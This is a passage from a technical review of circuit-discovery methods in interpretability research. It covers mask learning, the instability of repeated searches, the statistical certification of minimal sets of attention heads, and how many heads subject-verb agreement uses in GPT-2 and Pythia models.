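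Such masks have far more freedom than a head mask, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 32,491 connections but tens of millions of weights. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) tested how much DiscoGP can learn by itself on speech models. On telling 15 vowels apart, masks on HuBERT with completely random weights scored 77.3%. The trained model scored 79.8% with a normal classifier and 89.2% with masks. Wei and colleagues emphasise the gap between the trained and random models, which shows that the masks make use of training. But since masks on random weights reached 77.3%, DiscoGP's accuracy on grammar also needs a random-weights control before anyone credits all of it to GPT-2.

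A mask that keeps very few weights can still involve many heads. In the 2024 version, a mask over weights kept 3.2% of them on the agreement tasks, but these were spread over 72.7% of the model's components. The same paper has the closest equivalent to a head mask, which learns one gate for each whole head or MLP block. It reached 95.7% accuracy with 38.5% of the components.

A version of DiscoGP that gates only connections allows a fairer comparison between learned search and ACDC's greedy search, because the two methods keep nearly the same share of connections. DiscoGP reached 95.5% on agreement with 2.9% of connections, while ACDC reached 85.2% with 3.0%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) likewise concludes that trained masks tend to beat heuristic searches, because they choose connections jointly. The results for Edge Pruning suggest that this advantage depends heavily on how the masks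 are trained.

Yu and colleagues replaced everything outside the mask with zeros, which may put ACDC and EAP at a disadvantage because they choose connections by their effect when other values take their place. Yu and colleagues defend zeros by pointing out that, on agreement, mean ablation produces vectors that are still very similar to the originals (a cosine similarity of 0.88). But a mean over balanced sentences carries no information about grammatical number, even if the vectors are similar. They repeated the comparison with means on the name-completion task, and DiscoGP still scored higher, at 100% to 51.6%.

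*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* describes a trade-off between gradient estimates, which are fast but less faithful, and trained masks on connections, which are more faithful but need more compute. Its method uses gradient estimates to narrow down the candidates for mask training, and is 46% faster than the baseline methods at the same faithfulness. Masks on connections also take more memory, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of heads. Masks over heads largely avoid this problem. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* instead trains gates on whole blocks, smaller components and single neurons together, with a separate penalty for each level.

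Yu and colleagues also combined the masks for pairs of paradigms. With both sets of connections on, accuracy on the paradigm tested ranged from 80% to 100%, so adding one set rarely disrupted the other. The overlap between sets, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either set, was 18% to 21% between variants of determiner-noun agreement, 18% between the two reflexive paradigms, and 15% to 16% across the two groups. These figures are well above the roughly 1% expected for random sets of the same sizes, but closely related paradigms overlap only slightly more than the others.

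## Why repeated searches can return different heads

DiscoGP's masks for different paradigms shared 15% to 21% of their connections. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how much two searches on the same paradigm would share. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this kind of overlap for the greedy ACDC algorithm. They ran it three times on subject-verb agreement in each of five Pythia models (open language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), using new sentences of the same kind each time. Two runs on the same model shared 91% of their connections in the smallest model and 59% in the largest, with the other models in between. Every resulting set of connections preserved at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. DiscoGP may be more or less stable than ACDC, so the right baseline for its overlaps would be repeated runs of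 DiscoGP itself. Head masks can vary even more. In ten runs of causal head gating, only 1.4% of heads were facilitating for syntax every time.

### Four sources of disagreement

The first reason two searches can differ is that some heads are redundant. In the four-head example, A and B were equally good answers. If agreement takes ten steps and either of two heads can perform each step, every smallest sufficient set has ten heads, and there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such sets. On average, two of these sets picked at random share five of the 15 heads they contain between them, or a third, although both sets describe the same mechanism.

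When several sets of heads work equally well, randomness in the search decides which one it returns. Learned masks depend on random gates and on the order of the training sentences, and greedy searches have to break ties. Whole heads seem to be less affected than smaller components. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) repeated a search on ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences, with five seeds. Of the 180 heads that any run selected, 149 appeared in at least four runs, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. The sets averaged 158 heads, so the result may not hold for masks of five or ten heads. Some procedures remove nearly all of this randomness. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, the sets found with different seeds overlapped by 97% on average. But a procedure that always returns the same set may still be choosing one of many that work.

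The choice of test sentences matters because a head's effect varies from sentence to sentence. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a set of components as a statistical estimate. On three tasks, including subject-verb agreement, they redrew their data 100 times, repeated the whole search each time, and found that the selected sets were highly unstable. A larger sample or a better estimator reduces this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a second kind, in which rephrasing the prompts changes the result because different templates tend to activate different parts of the model. A better estimator or more sentences from the same template would not reduce it.

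Finally, when a search uses a score threshold, a small difference in score can change the number of heads it returns. With a threshold of 90%, the smallest set has two heads if the best pair scores 90.1%, but at least three if the best pair scores 89.9%.

### Ten training runs of one model

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much set sizes vary across ten training runs of Pythia-160m, which has 144 heads. The runs differ only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training texts.

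Their test, an interchange intervention, leaves every head running. For agreement, the model reads a base prompt that requires *is*, such as "The teacher near the doctors", and a donor prompt that requires *are*, such as "The teachers near the doctors". The two prompts have the same length and the same last word. At that word, the researchers replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads on the base prompt with those from the donor prompt. The intervention succeeds if the model then gives *are* a higher probability than *is*. A set counts as sufficient if the intervention succeeds on more than 90% of 1,000 such pairs. As with the similar copying test described earlier, the sizes of these sets are not comparable with those of masks that switch off all other heads.

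He and colleagues tested each of the 144 heads on its own. For larger sets, they ran a beam search over the 24 heads with the largest average effects. This search keeps the four best sets of each size and tries adding another head to each. They ran it on 256 of the 1,000 pairs, then tested the three best sets of each size on all 1,000. The table shows the results at the end of training for agreement and for indirect-object identification, the name-completion task about Mary and John.

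| Run | Indirect object: accuracy (%) | Heads in smallest set found | Best single head (%) | Agreement: accuracy (%) | Heads in smallest set found | Best single head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0 | 5 | 28.9 | 94.5 | 4 | 73.4 |
| Seed 1 | 98.1 | 2 | 86.5 | 98.0 | 3 | 60.3 |
| Seed 2 | 99.1 | 1 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 2 | 83.7 |
| Seed 3 | 90.6 | 3 | 75.4 | 97.9 | 3 | 31.8 |
| Seed 4 | 98.6 | 3 | 27.7 | 97.7 | 4 | 20.4 |
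| Seed 5 | 98.4 | 3 | 23.6 | 98.9 | 2 | 45.1 |
| Seed 6 | 98.9 | 2 | 61.4 | 96.4 | 2 | 40.1 |
| Seed 7 | 98.5 | 2 | 67.3 | 96.9 | 4 | 15.2 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9 | 1 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 3 | 42.1 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0 | 2 | 88.9 | 99.2 | 2 | 75.1 |

All ten models are at least 90% accurate on indirect objects, but the smallest set found has one to five heads, depending on the model. Sizes of one to three are exact for this task, because He and colleagues ruled out every smaller set. In the original run, they ruled out all single heads and pairs, so the true size is between three and five. For agreement, the smallest sets found have two to four heads. The sizes of two are exact because no single head reached 90%, but the beam search may have missed smaller sets where it found three or four heads.

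The success rate of the best single head is a poor predictor of how many heads the set will contain. In the original run, one head switches the verb in 73% of pairs, yet it took four heads to pass 90%. With seed 5, the best head switches the verb in only 45% of pairs, but two heads are enough to pass 90%. These are ten different models, so most of the variation comes from the models rather than the search. Even a careful head count from one model describes only one training run.

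The number of heads in the smallest set found also changes within a training run. He and colleagues compared successive checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) on four tasks, using only the 161 cases in which both checkpoints were at least 90% accurate and their accuracies differed by less than two points. The size of the set changed in 106 of the 161 cases at one or more of three thresholds (80%, 90% and 95%), and in 66 at the 90% threshold alone. In 33 of the 106, the change is certain because a single head was enough at one checkpoint and no single head was enough at the other. In some of the rest, the beam search may have found the smallest set at one checkpoint and missed it at the next. The head with the largest average effect was more stable than the size of the set, changing in only 21 cases.

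In the original run, accuracy on indirect objects stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set found grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times.

The smallest set of heads that meets a success threshold can change size even when the model changes very little. He and colleagues followed another model, with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, over the second half of its training. At five checkpoints, its best pair of heads succeeded on 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% of indirect-object prompts. The smallest set that met a 95% threshold therefore had two, three, three, three and two heads. It would have had two heads at every checkpoint if the threshold had been 90%.

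They also tested all 10,296 pairs of heads in this model and four others of the same design. In each model, exactly one pair passed 90%. This does not rule out redundancy or the existence of many smallest masks, because the interchange test treats redundant heads differently from a mask. When head A receives the donor's information and its back-up B keeps running, B still supplies the original answer, so a successful set may have to include both.

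### Small samples near a threshold

A set of heads with a true success rate of 89.5% will score above 90% in 39% of samples of 100 prompts. Sampling error this large can change the reported number of heads. In their GPT-2 models, He and colleagues placed the threshold half a point above the success rate of the best set of a given size and then tested every candidate. A set of that size wrongly appeared sufficient 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

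The Pythia runs gave a similar result. In 855 cases, the claim that one head fewer would suffice was false for every set the search had proposed. Estimates from 100 prompts still supported the claim 12% of the time, and 38% of the time when the best set was within two points of the threshold. Estimates from the 256 pairs used in the search supported it in 151 of the 855 cases (about 18%). The winning set's score on those pairs tends to be too high because the search picks the sets that score best on them, and part of a high score is luck.

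The alternative is to keep testing until the evidence is strong enough. He and colleagues use a stopping rule, which they call a certificate, that asserts a false claim at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. If a set's true success rate is $\mu$ and the threshold is $\tau$, the average number of interventions $n$ that any such rule needs is at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \tau)} \;\approx\; \frac{2\tau(1-\tau)\ln(1/\alpha)}{(\mu-\tau)^2}$$

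where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $\mu$ and $\tau$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a threshold of 90%, a set that succeeds 95% of the time takes at least 180 interventions, and one that succeeds 91% of the time takes at least 5,200. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the cost. In tests on seven larger models, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most $k$ heads suffices. For the other three, the threshold was 98% and the most-tested sets succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time, which 200,000 interventions per claim could not settle.

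### Why it is harder to show that no smaller set works

A researcher can show that some set of three heads is sufficient by finding one that passes, regardless of how the search found it or how many others exist. Showing that three is the minimum also requires ruling out every individual head and every pair.

He and colleagues certified a set of three heads and ruled out every smaller set for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 336 heads, on a task of recalling capital cities. Certifying the set took 100 interventions. Ruling out the single heads took 800, and the 56,280 pairs took 114,148. That is only about two per pair, because most pairs fail immediately, but the number of sets grows quickly with their size, and there are over six million sets of three. Across 16 combinations of model and task, they could establish the exact size of the smallest set in six.

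A mask found by greedy search or gradient descent identifies one set of heads that works. If that set has $k$ heads, the structure needs at most $k$, and studies that report $k as the number it needs are claiming more than they tested. This upper bound is still useful evidence for localisation, since a set of four heads is small whether or not three would be enough. It is much weaker evidence that one structure needs more heads than another, because the search may have done worse on one of them.

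### Combining the masks from several runs

Researchers who need a single mask have to combine the results of repeated searches. Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2022), in *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks*, looked for the heads that a multilingual version of BERT uses to parse sentences in each of seven languages. They trained the model on a language and then ran the gradient-importance loop described earlier. The resulting masks were unstable across random seeds, so they ran the procedure with four seeds per language and took the union, which keeps every head that any run selected. Stricter rules, such as keeping only the heads common to all four masks, gave worse results on their development data. Since the procedure begins with training, some of the instability may come from differences between the trained models rather than from the search.

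The ten-step example shows why the intersection does badly. If each of four runs picks one of the two heads for a step at random, all four agree on that step with probability 1/8. The intersection would keep 1.25 heads on average and lose most of the steps. The union contains both heads for a step with probability 7/8, so it would have 18.75 heads on average, nearly twice the ten needed.

A union of the four masks is therefore not minimal, even if each mask was. Choenni and colleagues did not need minimal masks, since they wanted masks robust enough to use in further training. Unions also help when comparing structures, because if two structures share the interchangeable heads A and B, both unions will probably contain both heads. But unions are larger than single masks, which raises the overlap expected by chance.

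If each step has two interchangeable heads, a majority vote over five runs keeps exactly one head per step, because one of the two must appear in at least three runs. With three interchangeable heads, the runs can split two, two and one, and the vote then keeps no head for that step. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a vote of this kind on agreement. They searched on five sets of sentences that differed in how common the nouns were, and kept the connections found in at least three of the five searches. In every model, this core preserved on average practically all of the accuracy of the five separate sets of connections, while the intersection of all five did much worse. Any combined mask needs its own test, because heads that work well in their original sets may not work together.

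Searches that return different components have not necessarily found different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the sets of components found for agreement with rare, medium and common nouns and tested each set on the other groups' sentences. The sets were at most two percentage points better on their own sentences than on the others. To check that this test could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table, depending on the first token. In these models, the sets for the two methods overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one method, and the components specific to one method did not help with the other.

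### Equal scores on familiar sentences

Two masks can also have the same score but behave differently on other sentences. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) gave an early demonstration with a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used gradient descent to train masks that removed half of the model's components while reproducing the full model's predictions, and repeated the search with 12 random seeds. The masks could also drop MLP blocks but never did.

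On new examples from the familiar data, all 12 subnetworks scored within 3 percentage points of the full model's 83.3%. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in structure. For example, "The actor ran" does not follow from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The full model was right on 33.0% of pairs like this, and the subnetworks ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetwork that scored 50.2% was right on 19.5% of pairs with subject and object swapped ("The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor"), while another scored 18.0% on the first type and 41.4% on the swapped pairs.

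When Bhaskar and colleagues removed 70% of the components, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on the familiar data but failed almost completely on HANS. Nine heads, which they called the heuristic core, appeared in all the subnetworks of both sizes. Twelve random subnetworks of the smaller size would have had practically no heads in common. Four of the nine mostly attend to words that occur in both sentences, which is enough to apply the crude rule that sentences with the same words follow from each other.

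The full model does worse without these heads, even though they appear to cause the errors. Removing one of them lowered its score on swapped subjects and objects from 86.7% to 45.4%, and removing three lowered it to 3.6%. On the familiar data, removing all three lowered the score by only 2.9 points, so a researcher who tested only familiar sentences would have thought them nearly dispensable. The heads that handle structure seem to build on the output of the heads that detect repeated words, so even heads that every search finds may not implement the rule by themselves.

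BLiMP's templates carry the same risk, even though the models are old and the task is not a minimal-pair test. In every sentence like "The sisters of Cheryl bake", the verb agrees with the first noun, which is also three words back. A mask could score perfectly by keeping heads that find the first noun, or heads that look three words back, without representing what a subject is. "In the kitchen the sisters bake" would reveal this, because both shortcuts would pick "kitchen" instead of "sisters".

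A mask may fail on the new sentences because it relies on a shortcut, or because the model uses different heads for different sentence types, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* suggests. A second search on the new sentences helps to separate the two explanations. If the second mask also works on the original sentences, the model has a more general mechanism that the first search missed. If each mask works only on the sentences used to find it, the model may have no single set of heads for the rule.

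### Checks for a mask

Researchers should run the search several times with new seeds on the same sentences, and several times with one seed on resampled sentences, to distinguish variation caused by the seed from variation caused by the sentences. They should report how often each head appears and how much the masks overlap. If the masks differ, they should test each one on the sentences used to find the others.

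Testing a mask on new sentences from the template used in the search shows only whether the search had enough data. A stricter test uses nouns and verbs that never occurred in the search, and the strictest changes the sentence structure, for instance by putting a relative clause between subject and verb. The full model's score on each set is the baseline, since a mask can't be expected to handle sentences that the full model gets wrong.

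Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each set of connections they found for their main task, copying a sequence, with 100 random sets of the same size, and each one beat all 100. Small head masks can pass this kind of test easily, because a model with ten random heads will usually do little better than a model with none. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones makes the test harder and more informative.

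Testing the complement, with the selected heads off and the rest on, shows whether the ability depends on the selected heads. As with DiscoGP's leftover networks, the ideal accuracy on minimal pairs is about 50%. If accuracy stays high, the model has back-ups, and a new search can look for a second sufficient set among the remaining heads. Accuracy far below 50% usually comes from the replacement values. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed their agreement sets, accuracy fell below 1%, presumably because the removed connections carried values from an altered sentence that favored the wrong verb.

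## How few heads a single grammatical structure needs

Researchers who count the heads a grammatical structure needs usually test subject-verb agreement. Their answers range from no identifiable head to a single head that is mostly responsible for agreement. In between, the interchange test on ten training runs of Pythia-160m gave sets of two to four heads, and Africa's greedy search on GPT-2 small returned twelve. Much of this range seems to come from differences in method.

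### No clear agreement head in GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on six structures, from "The athlete confuses" to "The farmer that the parents love confuses". For each prompt they computed the ratio

$$y = \frac{P(\text{wrong verb form})}{P(\text{right verb form})}$$

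They then ran the same prompt again, but set one head to the state it would have had if the subject had the opposite number. The head's effect is the average relative change in the ratio:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{swap}}}{y} - 1\right]$$

An effect of 0 means the head made no difference, and an effect of 9 means the wrong form became ten times as likely relative to the right one.

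For most structures, the heads' positive and negative effects roughly cancelled out, and Finlayson and colleagues suspected these effects were noise. The head with the most consistently positive effect was in the top layer, but its effect was usually small. When they zeroed each head instead, a head in the bottom layer mattered for every structure. The top layers had a joint effect, but no single head contributed much to it.

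The bottom-layer head always attends to the second word of the prompt, so they concluded that its contribution probably depends more on word position than on structure. In five of their six structures the second word is the subject, so attending to it is a good shortcut on these templates.

### One dominant head in Pythia

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia-1b, which has 128 heads, with prompts such as "The guard near the doctors". They replaced a head's whole output, but only at the last word before the verb. Let $G$ be the model's average margin for the right verb form, and let $G'$ be the margin for that same form after the subject changes number, which is normally negative. Their two scores are

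$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{mean}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G'}$$

where $G_{\text{mean}}$ is the margin with the head's output fixed at its mean, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the margin with the output taken from the prompt with the other subject.

By step 2,000 of 143,000, the model chose the right form for both members of 99.0% of pairs. It was still 94.8% accurate at the end of training, but by then a different head carried most of the information. The table gives the lower of the two scores for each head, in percent. Layer and head numbers start at 0.

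| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 48.4 | under 2 |
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

In the final model, fixing the output of the layer 13 head at its mean lowers the margin from 3.48 to 1.15, a necessity of 67%. Swapping its output takes the margin to −1.25, a sufficiency of 68%. Since $G$ is 3.48 and $G'$ is −3.48, any swap with a sufficiency above 50% reverses the model's average preference. This one head might therefore be enough in a study that counts reversed verbs, but a study that requires 90% of the margin would need more heads.

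Yao and colleagues repeated the test on ten training runs of Pythia-410m, which has 384 heads. At the end of training, the best head scored between 32% and 88%, and above 50% in seven runs. It was always in the last third of the layers. In six runs, a different head had led at step 2,000, and the top three heads changed in every run.

The MLP neurons that respond to plural subjects were more stable than the heads. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position and estimated how many of the top-ranked ones were needed to reach 50% necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, the number fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and 18 of these 21 were still among the 31 neurons needed at the end. The neurons affected the verb mainly through head 7 in layer 15 early in training, and later mainly through the layer 13 head. So a mask from one checkpoint may contain the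 wrong heads for a later one, even if the model detects plurals with mostly the same neurons.

These tests do not show that a mask with one head would work, because the other 127 heads kept running, and at least one of them probably takes part in agreement. The layer 13 head gets some of its information from the preposition. Swapping only what it takes from *near* had about half the effect of swapping only what it takes from *guard*. The vector at *near* can contain the subject's number only if an earlier head has put it there, and a test at the last word cannot find that head.

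### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is that the researchers swapped different things. Finlayson and colleagues took their method from a study of gender bias that swapped a head's attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ but not its values $v_j$. If they did the same with number, they would have missed most of what an agreement head does. In "The sisters of Cheryl", a head can move the plural by giving *sisters* a high weight. It would probably give *sister* the same high weight, so swapping only the weights would change nothing, while swapping the head's whole output would replace the plural with the singular. This fits GPT-2 small, where some of the heads that Africa found spread their attention over all the words before the verb, and it shifted only slightly when the subject changed number.

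Zeroing a head also removes its average output, a common problem with this method, so some of the damage in these results may be unrelated to agreement. Such damage is especially likely in the bottom layer, which feeds all the others.

The scoring is a less likely cause of the disagreement. Both studies compared the two verb forms, so a head would get no credit in either for making verbs more likely in general. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) show in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* that this choice can matter. They swapped head outputs in multilingual models and scored the results both by the rise in the right form alone and by the restored contrast between the two forms. The important heads were more similar across languages under the contrast score, perhaps because the other score also picks up heads that have no particular role in agreement. Using a ratio instead of a log margin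 can't explain the disagreement either. Swapping the layer 13 head in Pythia-1b moves the margin by 4.73, which multiplies the ratio $y$ by about $e^{4.73} \approx 113$, so such a head would have had an effect of over 100 on Finlayson and colleagues' scale.

Testing only the last word limits which heads a study can find, but it cannot make a weak head look strong. Finlayson and colleagues' results for single neurons are consistent with late heads moving information about grammatical number to the last word. The neurons' effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the top when at least one word separated the subject and verb, but kept rising when the verb came directly after the subject. They concluded that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one of which works only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

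However, the fall to zero suggests that they changed the neurons at the subject's position, because changes there in the last layer can't affect a prediction at a later word. The effects would then fall once heads have moved the subject's number to the end of the prompt. If the verb comes directly after the subject, the model predicts it at the subject's position, so no head has to move the number. A mask for "The athlete confuses" could therefore be very small, or empty, without showing how the model connects a subject to a distant verb.

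The models may still differ. But Pythia-160m has as many heads as GPT-2 small, and sets of four or fewer heads passed the interchange test in each of its ten runs. The most direct way to check whether the models differ would be to swap whole outputs in GPT-2 small on the 2021 prompts.

### Filler-gap dependencies

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used similar swaps to study filler-gap dependencies, also in Pythia-1b. "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there, while "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as *her*. The researchers swapped activations between such pairs and measured how the model's preference for the next token changed. At the verb, three heads stood out: heads 5 and 6 in layer 7, and head 2 in layer 9. Head 6 in layer 7 also ranks third for agreement in Yao and colleagues' final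 checkpoint, but its score there is only 6%.

Three prominent heads are good evidence that the mechanism is concentrated, but scoring heads individually does not show how many would be enough. For negative polarity items such as *ever*, the most influential heads depended on the construction that licensed the word, so one head count for the whole phenomenon would mean little. The location of the heads also varies. The filler-gap heads are in the middle layers and the main agreement heads are in late ones, while in the K-MSHC search on Gemma, the heads for determiner-noun agreement were mostly in the first seven layers.

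### Disrupting a tenth of the heads

If grammar depends on a few heads, we might expect disrupting many heads that follow syntactic links to do serious damage. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*. In "He sat on the chair", *chair* depends on *sat*, and *on* depends on *chair*. Each is a one-step link, so *sat* and *on* are two steps apart.

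Each head in GPT-2 XL was scored by how often its highest attention weight matched a link of a given type. The best head for the one-step link between verb and noun matched it in 41% of cases, and the best head for the two-step link between verb and preposition did so in 71%. When neighbouring words were excluded, the 71% fell to 57%, so adjacency explains only part of the accuracy on verb-preposition links.

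They then took the top 10% of heads for each link (120 of the model's 1,200) and flattened their attention. A flattened head keeps its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens it can attend to. The table shows the loss of accuracy on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, which tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context.

| Flattened heads | Loss on BLiMP (points) | Loss on LAMBADA (points) |
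|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for the one-step link | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for the two-step link | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All these losses were larger than those from flattening the same number of random heads. In eight of the nine pairs of links that Sashida and colleagues tested, heads for the two-step link typically mattered more than heads for the one-step link. The researchers conclude that models can pass on the same syntactic information by two partly overlapping routes.

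The combined loss is the best evidence of redundancy. If the losses from individual heads added up, flattening both sets would lower the BLiMP score by at most 1.35 + 4.81 = 6.16 points, and by less if the sets share heads. The actual drop was 7.11 points, as expected if some heads in one set can stand in for heads in the other. However, damage may also accelerate as more heads are disrupted, whichever heads they are.

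The small loss from the first set is weaker evidence, because flattening a head is milder than switching it off. If *The* is the first token of "The sisters of Cheryl", a flattened head at *Cheryl* still gives *sisters* a third of the remaining weight, so it can pass on the plural. Sashida and colleagues also chose these heads for how they handle prepositional phrases, which are irrelevant to most of BLiMP's paradigms. The flattened sets may not have included the main agreement heads. A loss of 1.35 points from flattening 120 heads is therefore compatible with one head moving most of the information about grammatical number in Pythia-1b.

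### What the MLP blocks contribute

All these head counts come from models with every MLP block running. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads with MLP blocks on ten sentence transformations, such as turning "The scientist discovered the formula" into a passive. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, they zeroed one head or one MLP block at a time and measured how far the probability of the right next token fell. Summed over all layers, MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and none was a bottleneck.

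A different choice of units or replacement values could change this split considerably. The model has 32 MLP blocks and 1,024 heads, so the average block had about 60 times the effect of the average head. But blocks are much larger than heads and hold about four fifths of the weights in each layer. Zeroing one component at a time can also inflate some effects and hide those of heads that other components can compensate for. The model needs its MLP blocks to predict words even in sentences that require no transformation, so some of the 65% may have little to do with grammar. A comparison task without a transformation would show how much.

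Yao and colleagues give a more specific account of what MLP blocks do in agreement. They reduced the mechanism in Pythia-1b to the layer 13 head and 18 neurons:

1. At the subject's position, ten neurons respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words.
2. The head moves the number to the last word before the verb.
3. There, eight neurons raise or lower the probability of particular verb forms. Five of the eight work against the right form, and replacing all five with their means increases the margin by 25%.

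These 19 components have a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. The head plus every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many components, scores 83% and 88%. The small set worked about as well with relative clauses, with new nouns and verbs, and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. But its sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight output neurons may work only directly after a noun phrase, in which case the model would need other neurons to finish the computation after an adverb.

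They also left out the first MLP block. Replacing its output at the subject's position with the mean raised the model's loss on the verb by 0.82, while doing the same to the block in layer 5 had almost no effect. They think the first block may build the plural that the later components pass on.

A mask that kept only the layer 13 head would leave all of these neurons running, but its size would not include them. The size of a head mask therefore estimates how many heads it takes to move information between words, not how many components create or use that information. To localise the whole computation, a search would have to gate the MLP neurons too.

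### One computation across many heads

A head count can also make a computation look more spread out than it is. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up the weights of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, without regard to the boundaries between heads. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top}$$

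where piece $c$ responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction to its output, $u_c$. Training finds pieces that let the model produce its normal output with as few of them as possible on any given text.

A layer's query matrix covers all its heads, as does its key matrix, so a single piece can affect several heads. The product of query and key in head $h$, which determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$, becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

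$$q_i^h \cdot k_j^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} a_c(i)\; s^h_{cc'}(i-j)\; b_{c'}(j)$$

Here $a_c(i)$ is how strongly query piece $c$ responds at position $i$, $b_{c'}(j)$ is how strongly key piece $c'$ responds at position $j$, and $s^h_{cc'}$ is the strength of their interaction in head $h$ at that distance. Switching off head $h$ deletes the whole sum for that head, while removing a query piece deletes its terms in every head.

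In the second layer, one query piece was active on nearly every token. One key piece was active on about 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and a few common words such as *the* and *and*. Together, they made most of the layer's six heads attend to earlier syntax boundaries. Some heads attended to boundaries a few tokens back, and another attended to boundaries much further back. A mask would have to keep most of the heads to preserve this behaviour, even though a single pair of pieces determines where they attend.

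The information the heads then move is spread over more pieces, with at least 17 pieces of the value matrix tending to be active together with the key piece. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know exactly how later layers use this information, though they suggest it helps with tasks such as closing brackets.

Another behaviour in the same layer matches individual heads much better. When the model reads a verb such as *is* or *seems*, it attends back to an earlier *it* or *there*. One head does most of this, and a second contributes less. So even within one layer, how well a head serves as a unit of analysis depends on the behaviour. Neither behaviour is the kind of rule BLiMP tests, and the model is very small, so these results leave open how often agreement or binding is split across heads as the syntax-boundary computation is.

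The same thing could happen with agreement. Suppose ten heads each add 0.3 to the margin by writing along the same direction in the residual stream. The total margin is 3, no single head matters much, and a mask that has to preserve 90% of the margin needs nine heads. But removing that direction from the heads' outputs reduces the margin to zero.

A head can also be too large a unit to mask. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that one direction in the 256-dimensional output of the layer 13 head accounts for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement. Replacing the other 255 dimensions with their means barely changed the margin. Those dimensions may carry information for other tasks, which masking the head would delete along with the information about grammatical number.

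However, directions are easier to overfit than on/off gates. Yao and colleagues found their direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping along it changes the model's choice of verb. Kumon and Yanaka found that this method's results varied considerably on sentences with new vocabulary, while ordinary activation swaps gave consistent results. Yao and colleagues tested the full set of 19 components on new nouns, but tested the single direction on prompts with the same 16 subject nouns they had used to train it.

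## How to measure whether two structures share heads

To find out whether subject-verb agreement and determiner-noun agreement use the same heads, researchers have to search for each structure's heads separately and compare the two lists. The lists may differ even if the mechanism is the same, and they may match only because both structures need heads that every task needs. To help tell these cases apart, researchers can test the model on one structure's sentences while running only the other structure's heads, or while removing them.

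### Overlap and chance

Let $K_A$ and $K_B$ be the heads that two masks keep. The simplest measure of sharing is the number of heads in both. The Jaccard index, which many papers call intersection over union, divides this number by the number of heads in either mask:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|K_A \cap K_B|}{|K_A \cup K_B|}$$

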